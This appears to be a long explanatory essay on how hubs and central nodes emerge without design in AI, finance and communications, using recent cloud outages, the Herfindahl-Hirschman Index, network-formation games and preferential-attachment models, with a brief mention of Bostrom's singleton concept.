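# How one actor could become the central node of AI, finance and communications without anyone deciding it

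## What does it mean for a central node to arise without anyone deciding it?

Emergent centralisation is concentration that results from many separate choices by people who were not aiming for it. People buy the software their colleagues already use, banks open accounts where other banks have theirs, and after some years a few organisations, or just one, handle a large part of a society's business. An account that traces an orderly outcome to the actions of people who did not intend it is called an invisible-hand explanation. The process is familiar in single markets, but it is harder to say whether it could put one company or state at the centre of artificial intelligence, finance and communications together.

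A recent Microsoft outage shows the ordinary form of a central node that nobody decided to create. On 12 November 2026, around midday in the United States, Microsoft's email service Outlook, meeting software Teams and AI assistant Copilot began to fail. By the next day, a judge in Manchester had sent a jury home, British police could not receive crime reports online, and some Hong Kong banks had disruptions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had trouble connecting to Microsoft's tools, according to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026). Microsoft blamed a technical fault during an upgrade and found no sign of an attack. In January, it had counted more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the suite that includes these products.

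These customers each had their own reasons for buying from Microsoft, and none of them chose to fail together. The most common reason, according to Wired reporters quoted in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World* (Heer, 2026), was that many organisations had used Windows computers for decades and had long dealings with the company. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that as many as 99% of British civil servants use Microsoft to communicate. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, told Breese that there isn't necessarily a British product good enough to buy instead. That is a sound reason for a government department to choose Microsoft, but the department has no cause to consider what happens when the hospital, the court and the police force all reason the same way.

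### Nodes, hubs and market shares

A node is a participant in a network, such as a person, firm, bank or state. A link is a connection between two participants, such as a contract, an account or a data feed. A hub is a node that has far more links than most others, or one that much of the traffic passes through. A node can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a clearing house might connect two groups of five banks through a link to one bank in each group. It would have only two links, but every payment between the groups would go through it, because the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of banks in different groups would have no other way to reach each other.

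A central node is a hub that most others in a system cannot avoid without serious disadvantage. A large hub is not necessarily central, because its users may depend on it to different degrees. In the November outage, members and staff at Westminster lost email for much of the day, but the House of Commons chamber sat as usual. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026) attributes this to continuity arrangements and adds that not all of Parliament's digital services rely on Microsoft. The same hub was close to indispensable to hospitals, where Breese describes staff falling back on paper records and cancelling operations, including caesareans.

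An outage also shows only the harm of losing a supplier overnight, which is different from leaving with several years' notice. French public servants, for example, have La Suite, a set of open-source office tools that came out of a long effort to build technology in-house. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that quitting Microsoft and Amazon tomorrow would be "totally impossible" for Britain, but that critical services could be spread across a couple more providers. Using several competing providers at once is called multi-homing, and where it is easy, even a very large hub may not be a central node.

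People who know a system well can still disagree about what is avoidable in it. In October 2025, the messaging app Signal stopped working for more than an hour when Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, broke down. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, answered critics by saying that worldwide calls with little delay need an existing global network of computers, which costs billions to build. Signal therefore had no alternative, she argued, to AWS and its few peers. heise's *No realistic alternative* found gaps in this argument, since the messenger Threema reports needing only two servers in Switzerland. Threema is much smaller, so the comparison proves little. But even if Whittaker is entirely right, her argument shows only that Signal needs one of a few large cloud providers, not that it needs Amazon in particular.

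For markets there is a standard measure of concentration. A firm's market share is its percentage of the total sales in a market, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with only one firm has the maximum index, 10,000. American merger authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

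Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms, because n equal firms each hold 100/n per cent of the market and the squares of their shares add up to 10,000/n. The ten equal widget makers in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* have an index of 1,000. The Justice Department's four firms are equivalent to about 3.8 equal ones. If one of the four held 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the market would still have four firms, but the index would double from 2,600 to 5,200, equivalent to about 1.9 equal firms.

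The HHI leaves out two things that matter for central nodes. It covers one market at a time, so a firm with 30 per cent of payments and 30 per cent of cloud computing produces the same two figures as two unrelated firms with those shares would. It also ignores links between firms, so the clearing house between the two groups of banks could have tiny revenues and barely affect the index.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

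A large hub is the most modest and most common kind of central node, and several can exist at once. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists separate failures at Microsoft, AWS, Google and the internet company Cloudflare. In October, a power cut at a Google data centre in London disrupted HSBC, Lloyds and the payments firm Revolut, showing that British banking depended heavily on at least one company other than Microsoft that month.

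A monopoly in one system is a stronger condition, in which one supplier holds all or nearly all of a market. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) describes over-reliance on "a few cloud monopolists", but one market cannot have several monopolists in this strict sense. Three cloud companies with equal market shares would give an HHI of 3,333, far above the American threshold for high concentration, but a customer of one could in principle move to another. Mir's call for antitrust action does not depend on there being a strict monopoly, but one would have to exist for everything to end up with one company, as some might predict.

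A still stronger case is one actor holding the hubs of several systems. The AWS outage of October 2025 resembles this. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) lists the AI company Perplexity, Signal, several European mobile operators and some British banks among those affected, and *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet* (Weiss, 2025) adds a cryptocurrency exchange and an online broker. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left one database service in Northern Virginia with an empty address record, so programs could no longer find it. Other AWS services relied on the database, and some were still recovering more than eleven hours after engineers had corrected the record.

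So a fault in one firm reached AI, communications and finance on the same day. But Amazon was a hub only in computing, which parts of the other three systems relied on. It did not run the banks or the phone networks, and encryption kept it from reading Signal's messages. A shared supplier is weaker evidence of a central node than a shared owner, and sometimes it is only a guess that the supplier is shared. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down within hours of each other. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to "impacted compute partners" for a failure at its Memphis data centre, but OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that no public information confirmed a shared cause.

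The last outcome is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

None of the hubs described so far comes close to this. Microsoft cannot tax the governments that buy its software, and those governments can regulate it, sue it or stop buying. A hub's holder also cannot rule out threats to itself. Haranas reports that drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers had to move their work elsewhere.

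A singleton need not be a hub. Bostrom says one could form because all advanced cultures come to share the same values, or because a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can enforce it, everyone else has an interest in joining. That route is in a sense unplanned, and it has no centre. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because political units have grown larger through history, and that it could be good, bad or neutral.

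### How much design is compatible with "nobody decided"?

"Without anyone deciding it" can describe more than one situation, and much of the disagreement over unplanned power arises because people don't say which one they mean. At one extreme, nobody is trying to create a hub. For example, travellers each cross a river at its shallowest point, their tracks converge there, and a town grows up at the ford.

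In the usual commercial case, each participant seeks its own growth or convenience and nobody chooses the overall pattern. Microsoft, for example, wanted every one of its 450 million subscriptions and worked to get them. There is some evidence from Britain that buyers don't plan the pattern either. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained in UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026) that the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on IT or with whom. A government without those figures is unlikely to have planned its overall spending, though this is not evidence of what the sellers intended.

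In other cases someone builds a hub on purpose but does not foresee the power it will bring. Banks might set up a common messaging service to make payments faster, and a government might find years later that it can shut a rival country out of the service. In the most deliberate cases, an actor plans to dominate from the start, as when a company buys up its competitors to become the only supplier.

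Only planned dominance is clearly outside emergent centralisation. The hub with unforeseen power is a mixed case, because someone planned the hub but not its power. These degrees describe how a position arose, but its character can change later. A firm that reached the centre of a market without planning to may notice its position and spend heavily to keep it. To tell the cases apart, an outsider needs evidence about intentions and about what would have happened otherwise, and getting that evidence is a separate problem.

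### The argument in five steps

The claim that one actor could become central to AI, finance and communications without anyone deciding it is a chain of five claims. Each can be false even if the ones before it are true. The later questions cover these claims.

1. Local choices favour hubs. Buyers, each judging for itself, tend to pick what is already large or widely used. This fails where people value independence enough to pay for it, or where a small supplier does the job as well.
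2. The feedback leaves one hub and not several. Onwurah argues that dependence on a few American suppliers keeps homegrown alternatives from developing, so that today's choices narrow tomorrow's. But her complaint is about a few suppliers. Feedback that kills off small rivals may leave three or four giants standing.
3. The same actor holds the hubs of different systems. Success in cloud computing would have to carry over into payments or telephone networks, through ownership, shared customers or technical dependence. It fails if each system has its own winner.
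4. Centrality becomes control. The November outage showed that many organisations depended on Microsoft, which is not the same as Microsoft being able to direct them. For that, the hub must be a chokepoint, meaning that its holder can deny others something they cannot get elsewhere, and the holder must be free to use the threat.
5. The position survives resistance. Customers diversify, courts intervene, states pay for substitutes. Britain has put £500 million into a sovereign AI fund and £1 billion into AI hardware, by a minister's account to Parliament after the outage. Whether such sums are enough is another matter: Breese cites an IPPR finding that less than £1 in every £6 the public sector spends with its largest technology suppliers goes to British companies.

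The whole chain is less likely than any single step in it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had. The chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it would be 59 per cent. The chances have to be conditional on the earlier steps because the steps are not independent. An actor that already controls one system can use its money and leverage to gain the next. The order of the steps is partly a convenience, since the third may be much more likely after the fourth has succeeded than before.

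A company can gain a great deal of power even if the process fails late in the chain. One that controlled only payments would have stopped short at the third step, but its customers might still worry about its power over them. A singleton can also arise in other ways. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and deliberately uses it to stop others from catching up, without having been a hub beforehand.

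## How can sensible individual choices add up to a hub?

Suppose 200 banks all need to pay one another. If every pair keeps its own two-way link, each bank maintains 199 links, and the whole system has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900. If every bank instead opens an account with one intermediary, the system needs only 200. Each bank only has to compare maintaining 199 links with maintaining one, so it can choose the intermediary without wanting a hub or knowing how many links the whole system would otherwise need.

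The number of links an intermediary saves grows quickly with the number of banks. Twenty banks would need 190 direct links, and 2,000 banks would need almost two million. But two intermediaries save almost as many links as one. If each serves 100 banks and the two are linked, they need 201 links, compared with 200 for a single intermediary serving all 200 banks. Something else has to explain why banks pick the same intermediary.

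### Reasons to join the largest

One reason is economies of scale, which lower the cost per customer as a supplier grows. If a payment system costs £20 million a year to run however many banks use it, each bank's share is £1 million with 20 banks but only £100,000 with 200. A bank that chooses the cheapest offer will therefore usually choose the largest supplier.

A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as more people join, whereas economies of scale make it cheaper to provide. A bank gets more use from a payment system that reaches 150 of its trading partners than from one that reaches 30, even if the smaller system has better software. The two effects often occur together but don't have to. A large bakery may have lower costs than a small one, for example, but its bread doesn't become more valuable to a customer when other people buy it.

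*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gives learning by doing as another reason hubs form. Central nodes have access to more information and relationships, so others link to them to share in what they learn. New nodes may also simply be more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links, a growth rule called preferential attachment.

The common choice is also safer. A buyer who can't judge the products may reasonably take other people's choices as a sign of quality, and a manager whose unusual supplier fails has to justify the choice more than one whose supplier failed everybody at once. Farrell and Newman describe a related advantage of established hubs, which they call focal power. A challenger needs a better product and also has to persuade many users to move at about the same time. Their example is Facebook, which even a medium-sized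 group finds hard to leave unless its members know that everyone else is leaving too.

After a while, switching costs create lock-in. If switching to a rival would save a bank £50,000 a year but retraining staff and moving data would cost £400,000, the bank would need eight years to recover its money, so it may stay with a supplier it wouldn't choose today.

Farrell and Newman say this doesn't apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. A wheat buyer, for example, gains little from buying from the same farmer as everyone else.

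### Hubs among identical players

These reasons mostly explain why a hub keeps growing once it is ahead. Game theorists have studied a harder case, in which all the players start out identical. They usually model a hub as a star, a network in which one player is linked to all the others, who have no links to each other.

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, gave each player i a payoff that depends on the distance to everyone else:

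payoff of i = Σ δ^d(i,j) − c × (number of i's links)

The sum runs over all other players j whom i can reach. The distance d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. A direct contact is therefore worth δ, a contact's contact is worth the smaller amount δ², and so on. Each player loses c for every link they have. Both players must agree to form a link, but either can cut it. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting a link and no missing link would benefit one player without hurting the other.

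A player gains δ − δ² by turning a two-step contact into a direct one. If links cost less than this, everyone links to everyone. If they cost more, a star gives the highest total payoff, up to a cost of δ + (n − 2)δ²/2 for n players. Above that, having no links gives the highest total payoff.

But the star is pairwise stable only if each link costs no more than δ. Above that, a link costs the centre more than the centre gains from the player at the other end, so it cuts links. It ignores the benefit to the other players, who reach each other through it. A hub can therefore be worth having for the group even when no player is willing to be one.

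The answer changes when only the player who starts a link pays for it and the other player's consent isn't needed, as in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000). Web links and citations work roughly this way. In the version where benefits flow in both directions, a star in which the outer players pay can be a Nash equilibrium at link costs up to δ + (n − 2)δ², meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choices. Each outer player reaches the centre and n − 2 other players through a single link.

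### An example with five players

Suppose a direct contact is worth 8 to a player, a contact two steps away 4, three steps away 2 and four steps away 1. These values come from the formula with δ = ½, multiplied by 16. Player A is at the centre of a star, linked to B, C, D and E, and each link subtracts 6 from the total of each player it joins.

A has four direct contacts and four links to pay for, so its payoff is 4 × 8 − 4 × 6 = 8. B has one direct contact and three at two steps, for a payoff of 8 + 3 × 4 − 6 = 14. The possible changes are all unattractive:

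- If A cuts a link, it saves 6 and loses a contact worth 8.
- If B cuts its link to A, its payoff falls from 14 to zero.
- If B and C add a link, each turns a contact worth 4 into one worth 8, but pays 6 for it.
- If B replaces its link to A with one to C, its payoff falls to 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 10.

Raising the cost of a link to 10 shows how much depends on who pays.

| Who pays for a link | Cost | Centre's payoff | Each outer player's payoff | Does the star hold? |
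|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 6 each | 8 | 14 | Yes |
| Both ends | 10 each | −8 | 10 | No, the centre cuts links |
| Only the outer player | 10 | 32 | 10 | Yes |

A fee could sustain the star in the middle row. If each outer player gave the centre 3, the centre would have 4 and the others 7 each, leaving everyone better off than with no network. Commercial intermediaries solve the problem in much the same way. Hojman and Szeidl (2008), in *Core and periphery in networks*, found that a star could persist when players bargain over links and pay each other, and that the centre still earned more than the others.

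The model can have more than one equilibrium, though, so an equilibrium is not a forecast. At a cost of 10, no network is also an equilibrium, because the first link would bring only 8. The result also depends heavily on details such as whether information loses value with distance. *Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay* (De Jaegher and Kamphorst, 2010) recounts that if it loses none, Bala and Goyal's strict equilibrium is a star whose centre pays for every link. With a small loss, a star paid for by the outer players best withstands rising costs, but large populations can also settle into long, spread-out networks.

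### When the centre can charge for passage

In Jackson and Wolinsky's stable star, the centre earns less than anyone else, so it doesn't much resemble a powerful intermediary. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, let the centre take a share of the trade that passes through it. Every pair of connected players creates a surplus of 1. If the two are directly linked, they split it equally. If they can reach each other only through one intermediary, each of the three gets a third. If there are two separate routes, competition between them drives the intermediaries' share to zero.

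An outer player in a star could avoid the intermediary by linking directly to another outer player, but this would raise its share of their trade only from 1/3 to 1/2. If the link costs more than that gain of 1/6, the player does better to keep paying the centre, even though it knows exactly what the centre takes.

Players who want to become intermediaries also break up more equal networks. In a ring, everyone has two routes to everyone else, so nobody can charge for passage. But two players on opposite sides can link to each other and each cut one old link. This turns the ring into a line with them in the middle, where they can charge the others. For large groups and link costs between 1/6 and 1/2, the star is the only network that survives all such moves by one or two players under Goyal and Vega-Redondo's strict test.

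Under the payoff formulas in Goyal (2018), *Heterogeneity and Networks*, the centre of a star of 200 players earns about 100 times as much as each of the others, although all 200 began as equals. Any connected network with 199 links would create the same total surplus in this model, so the centre's higher earnings don't come from the star being especially productive.

The centre must also be able to handle everyone's traffic. When Goyal and Vega-Redondo limited the number of links per player, they got several interconnected hubs, each with its own followers. In *Network Formation with Productivity as Decay* (Charoensook 2012), information loses more value when it passes through a player with many links. Players may then avoid the most connected players, and the network can even split into separate pieces.

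### Who becomes the hub?

If all players are identical, the theory doesn't determine which of them ends up at the centre, which makes it hard for people to coordinate. *In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) tested this with 234 participants, mostly economics and business students, who played in groups of six for 30 rounds. In each round, they decided at the same time which links to pay for. A link cost 24 points and an ordinary direct contact was worth 16, so the theory predicted stars in which the outer players paid for the links.

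Groups of identical players almost never formed a star, with one player at the centre. Only 2 of their 35 networks in the last five rounds were stars, and neither was an equilibrium. Stars were much more common when one member was worth 32 points to the others instead of 16. In the last five rounds, 15 of 20 networks were stars when everyone knew who this member was, and 25 of 30 were stars when players had to find out by playing. The valuable player was at the centre of every one of these stars, although a star around an ordinary player would also have been an equilibrium in the game with known values. Lowering the cost of one player's own links had much less effect.

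The groups were small and the participants saw the whole network after each round, so the experiment can't establish how thousands of firms would behave. It does suggest that a visible advantage helps people agree on a hub, and the advantage may not have to be large. In a model Goyal describes, people can gather information themselves or link to someone who has it, and both take effort. If one person can gather it with slightly less effort than everyone else, and linking takes little enough effort, that person becomes the only hub. So the fact that one actor is far more central than the others is poor evidence that it is far more capable.

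### Seeking well-connected partners

People often choose partners because those partners are well connected. *Network Evolution Based on Centrality* (König and Tessone, 2018) models what happens if everyone does this. At each step, the model picks a node at random. With probability α, this node forms a link to the most central node that it isn't yet linked to. Otherwise, it loses the link to its least central partner. α therefore measures how often nodes can form new links compared with how often they lose old ones.

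Linking to the most central player can be a sensible rule for the person following it. In one of König and Tessone's examples, players benefit more from effort when their partners also make an effort, and the best-connected players make the most effort. A player therefore raises their own payoff the most by linking to the most central player. They don't need to know the whole network, because looking only among their partners' partners leads to the same result.

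If α is below ½, most nodes lose links faster than they gain them. They keep the link to the most central node longest, so a few hubs emerge early and stay. In a network of 200 nodes with α = 0.4, an ordinary node gains a link with probability 0.4 and loses one, if it has any, with probability 0.6. In the long run, about 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of nodes have at least one link, and about two thirds of those have at least two. Because all nodes link to the same top nodes in the same order, the first has about 133 links, the second about 89 and the third about 59.

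If α is above ½, the same preference for well-connected nodes produces a nearly uniform network. Nodes soon link to the best-connected nodes and then go on to link to the rest. At α = 0.6, a typical node lacks only about two of its 199 possible links. The change from one form to the other around ½ is sharper in larger networks. Whether this preference creates hubs therefore depends on how many links people can form and keep.

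The sparse networks are nested, meaning that a poorly connected node's partners are also partners of the better-connected nodes. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reviews reports of this pattern in world trade and in relations between organisations. König and Tessone cite work that found a close match between their model and a European interbank payment network. These findings support the model but don't prove its mechanism, since other processes can also produce nested networks.

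### The costs that nobody counts

Bala and Goyal found that the networks in their model are often efficient, and the star network in Jackson and Wolinsky's model gives the highest total payoff over a wide range of costs. But the centre never breaks down in either model. We can use the five-player example to see what changes when it does.

When each link costs 6 at either end, the star has a total payoff of 64. The five players could also form a ring, where each has two direct contacts and two more that are two steps away. Each player would get 2 × 8 + 2 × 4 − 12 = 12, or 60 in total, so the star is slightly better. Suppose, though, that player A, the hub of the star, fails 10 per cent of the time, and that the players pay for their links regardless. When A fails in the star, nobody can reach anybody. In the ring, the other four still form a line. The average total is 52.8 for the star and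 54.8 for the ring.

The star is still stable. A backup link between B and C would bring each of them 4 when A is working and 8 when it isn't, an average of 4.4, for a cost of 6, so no pair has reason to build one. A ring would need several players to change their links together, and some of the benefit of each new link would go to players who weren't paying for it. In this example, the ring is better for the group whenever A fails more than one time in 15, but the star remains stable until A fails one time in four.

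A bank deciding whether to join a hub considers its own risk of an outage. It has little reason to consider that, once it joins, other banks will have one fewer partner they can reach if the hub fails. This effect on other banks is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who have no say in the choice that causes it.

Bargaining power builds up in a similar way. Suppose that the payment system costing £20 million a year has a rival with the same costs. With 100 banks as customers, the rival can break even by charging each £200,000, but if all but 20 move to the larger system, it must charge each remaining bank £1 million. The larger system, now with 180 customers, costs about £111,000 per customer to run and can charge each almost £1 million before the rival becomes cheaper. Each bank that moved saved money at the time, and no single departure made much difference to the rival. The power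 can also pass to someone outside the market. Farrell and Newman argue that firms building centralised networks for efficiency and market power inadvertently give states a way to put pressure on other countries.

Joining a hub can benefit others, because new members make a network more useful to existing ones. At a link cost of 10, the five players ended up with too little centralisation because the centre wouldn't form links that mainly helped the others. Individual choices can produce too much or too little centralisation, depending on how these benefits compare with the added fragility and loss of bargaining power.

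### What the models leave out

Everyone in these models is free to join or leave. In practice, a government can order firms to use a particular system, and a dominant supplier can refuse to serve customers who also use a rival. A hub formed through this kind of pressure could look the same on a diagram as one that people joined because it was cheap.

The players also can't buy each other. In reality, two hubs with 100 customers each can merge into one with 200 without any customer making a new choice. The centre of a star does little except accept or cut links, whereas a real company can advertise, sell below cost for a few years or make its product incompatible with others. Farrell and Newman write that centralised networks typically reflect, among other things, businesses' incentives to create monopolies or near-monopolies.

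Law can prevent a hub from forming or create one. A rule that competing networks must carry each other's messages removes much of the reason to join the largest, because customers of a smaller network can reach the same people. Competition authorities can also block mergers. But a licence that only one firm holds, or a requirement to send all trades through one clearing house, creates a central node whatever users prefer.

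## When does the process end with one hub and not several?

Preferential attachment, often summed up as "the rich get richer", is the tendency of new nodes to link to well-connected ones. A hub can gain links for ever while its share of all links falls, if the rest of the network grows faster. Whether one hub ends up with nearly all the links depends on how strongly a node's existing links attract new nodes.

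### The exponent

Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, modelled a network that gains one node at a time. Each newcomer makes one link to an existing node, and the chance that it picks node i depends on the number of links kᵢ that node i already has:

probability of choosing i = kᵢ^γ / (k₁^γ + k₂^γ + … + kₙ^γ)

The exponent γ measures how strongly a node's existing links attract new ones. A node with 20 links is 2^γ times as likely to get the next link as a node with 10, which is about 1.4 times at γ = ½, twice at γ = 1 and eight times at γ = 3. At γ = 1, the larger node therefore stays about twice as large. The ratio of their sizes tends to shrink when γ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

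At γ = 1, the network has many hubs of different sizes. Every link has two ends, so after t newcomers there are about 2t link ends, and a node with k links gets the next link with probability k/2t. At this rate, a node's number of links grows in proportion to √t. The largest hub therefore has around 1,000 links in a network of a million nodes, or 0.1 per cent of the total, and around 10,000 in a network of 100 million, or 0.01 per cent. The hub keeps growing, but its share shrinks because so many new nodes arrive that can attract links of their own.

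No giant hubs form when γ is below 1. The paper's formulas imply that at γ = ½, the largest node in a network of a million nodes has only about 50 links.

When γ is above 1, a single node ends up linked to nearly all the others. Suppose a network has one hub with 10,000 links and 10,000 nodes with one link each. If γ is 1.5, the hub's weight is 10,000^1.5, or a million, while the other nodes have a combined weight of 10,000. The hub therefore has a 99 per cent chance of getting the next link, and that chance rises as the network grows.

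### One node linked to every other

If γ is above 2, there is even a chance that the first node is linked to every later one, without exception. Suppose this has happened for the first N newcomers. The first node has N links and a weight of N^γ, and each of the N others has one link and a weight of 1. The next newcomer therefore chooses the first node with probability

N^γ / (N^γ + N) = 1 / (1 + N^(1−γ))

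The chance that this goes on for ever is the product of these probabilities for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At γ = 3, each factor is 1/(1 + 1/N²), and the product begins

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × …

After five factors the product is 0.33. The later factors are so close to 1 that the product does not shrink to zero. A formula found by Euler gives the product of all the terms (1 + 1/N²) as sinh(π)/π, or about 3.68, so the probability is the reciprocal, π/sinh(π), or about 0.27.

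Most of the risk that a newcomer will bypass the first node comes early. Once the first node has ten links and no newcomer has gone elsewhere, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting every later link. The first and second nodes start with one link each, so each has a 0.27 chance of becoming the universal hub, regardless of quality.

At γ = 2, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product of the first N is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks to zero as N grows. One node still ends up with nearly all the links, but some newcomers will link to other nodes.

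The borderline case, γ = 1, is sensitive to details. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner changed how attractive nodes are before any newcomer has chosen them, and left everything else linear. If these nodes are a tenth as attractive as before, the paper's formulas give a largest hub of about 30,000 links in a network of a million nodes, up from around 1,000. The hub's share still shrinks as the network grows, but far more slowly. Customers' distrust of firms that have no customers could have a similar effect.

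### A fixed set of rivals

In that model every newcomer is also a potential hub. Many markets instead have a few suppliers and a stream of customers who will never compete with them. The standard model for this is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each colour represents a supplier, and each ball represents one of its customers. The pull of size is linear, meaning that a supplier's chance of winning the next customer is proportional to the number it already has.

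The share of red balls settles at a level that nobody could have predicted. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one colour ends up with more than 90 per cent. Linear feedback therefore produces a lasting, random split. An observer who found a market divided 90 to 10 might look for a reason in the products even though the split arose by chance.

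*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) traces the use of such urns for competing technologies to the economist Brian Arthur. In the paper's version, a supplier with k customers has a pull of α × k^β, where α is its product's quality and β plays the role of γ.

| Exponent | Growing network | Fixed rivals of equal quality | Fixed rivals of unequal quality |
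|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No giant hubs | Equal shares | Stable shares, larger for better products |
| Exactly 1 | Many hubs, each with a shrinking share | Lasting random split | The best product's share tends to 100 per cent |
| Above 1 | One node linked to nearly all | One random winner | One winner, not always the best |

When β is below 1, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in share. If one of two products is 10 per cent better, it ends up with about 55 per cent of the market at β = 0.5 and about 72 per cent at β = 0.9. When β is above 1, a head start can outweigh quality. At β = 2, the better product will most likely lose in a large market if it starts with less than about 48 per cent of the customers.

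Arthur (1983) found in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that choice under increasing returns can lead to an inefficient outcome even if every individual chooses rationally, and that market shares can become locked in. In a simple example, half of all buyers prefer product A and half prefer B, but any buyer will take the other product once it is at least 10 users ahead. Buyers arrive in random order, so the lead moves up and down. On average it reaches 10 after 100 buyers, and from then on everyone buys the leading product. If that is A and its lead has grown to 1,000, a subsidy for B must be worth more to each buyer than 990 extra users to win back even the people who prefer B. A much smaller subsidy would have been enough before the lead reached 10.

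A lasting lead is much easier to get than a monopoly. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives exact conditions for both when rivals are equal and each attracts new customers with strength F(k), where k is the number it already has. From some point on, one rival wins every new customer if the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite. If F(k) = k^β, this requires β above 1. A permanent lead requires only that the sum of 1/F(k)² be finite, which means β above ½. When β is between ½ and 1, one firm eventually takes the lead for good, but the firms' shares become more and more equal.

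A hub can be far larger than its closest rival and still have a tiny share of all links. *Persistent Hubs and Sharp Asymptotics in Eigenvector Preferential Attachment Trees* (Dey, 2026) studies networks in which newcomers prefer to link to nodes whose neighbours are themselves central. Dey proved that one hub eventually leads for good. According to the paper's formulas, that hub would have about 9,300 links in a network of a million nodes, compared with about 190 for the second largest. This is less than 1 per cent of the total, and the hub's share tends to zero as the network grows.

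### When nodes differ in quality

In practice, latecomers overtake established firms, which rarely happens in a model where only size counts. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, therefore gave each node a fitness η, which represents, for example, the quality of a company's products. A newcomer chooses a node with probability proportional to η × k, so the exponent of k is still 1.

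Whether one hub dominates depends on how common very fit nodes are. If all nodes are equally fit, the oldest tend to be the largest, as before. If fitness varies and nodes close to the maximum fitness arrive often enough, fitter nodes overtake older ones, but the leader's share of links keeps falling as similarly fit competitors arrive. If such nodes are rare enough, the network enters what Bianconi and Barabási call a condensed phase, by analogy with a gas whose particles collect in the lowest energy state. They predicted that the fittest node would then keep a fixed share of all links, however large the network became.

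Suppose, for example, that fitness lies between 0 and 1 with density 3(1 − η)², so that only one node in 1,000 has a fitness above 0.9. The predicted share is

1 − ∫ 3(1 − η)² × η/(1 − η) dη = 1 − ½ = ½

so one node would hold half of all links. No exponent above 1 is needed for this, only a scarcity of good competitors.

Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016) proved in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* that the prediction of a single dominant node is wrong for a class of fitness distributions that includes this one. Half of the links do go to nodes with fitness close to the maximum. But many nodes share these links, fitter ones keep joining them, and even the largest node's share tends to zero.

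This takes a very long time. In the example, their results imply that the largest node in a network of N nodes was typically on the order of the (ln N)³-th to arrive, or roughly the 2,600th in a network of a million nodes and the 21,000th in a network of a trillion. In *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks*, Ferretti and Bianconi (2008) simulated 10,000 networks for up to 100,000 steps and concluded that a long-lasting winner does emerge, but is typically not the fittest node. As the winner gained links, newcomers became less likely to overtake it. For a market of realistic size, the simulations may be a better guide than the limit, and they suggest that a leader can keep a large share long after better competitors arrive.

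### Many hubs on the way to one

Networks can also be slow to reach their long-run form when the exponent is above 1. Eventually, nearly all nodes should be attached to one hub, or to a few if each newcomer makes several links. Yet a model with an exponent of about 1.15 closely reproduced the structure of the internet, which has many hubs of different sizes. Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008) started from this paradox in *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*.

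If each newcomer makes two links, the network should end up with two hubs and almost every other node linked only to those two, but it may have to grow extremely large first. Nodes with three links should be very rare in that final state, so their proportion roughly indicates how far the process has gone. At an exponent of 1.15, the proportion in a network of N nodes is approximately 3.9 × N^(−0.15). For 10,000 nodes, about the number of separate networks that made up the internet, the formula gives 98 per cent. The formula is meant to hold only when the proportion is small, so such a high result means that a network of this size must be very far from its final state. The proportion is still 12 per cent at 10 billion nodes and falls to 1 per cent only at about 10¹⁷ nodes.

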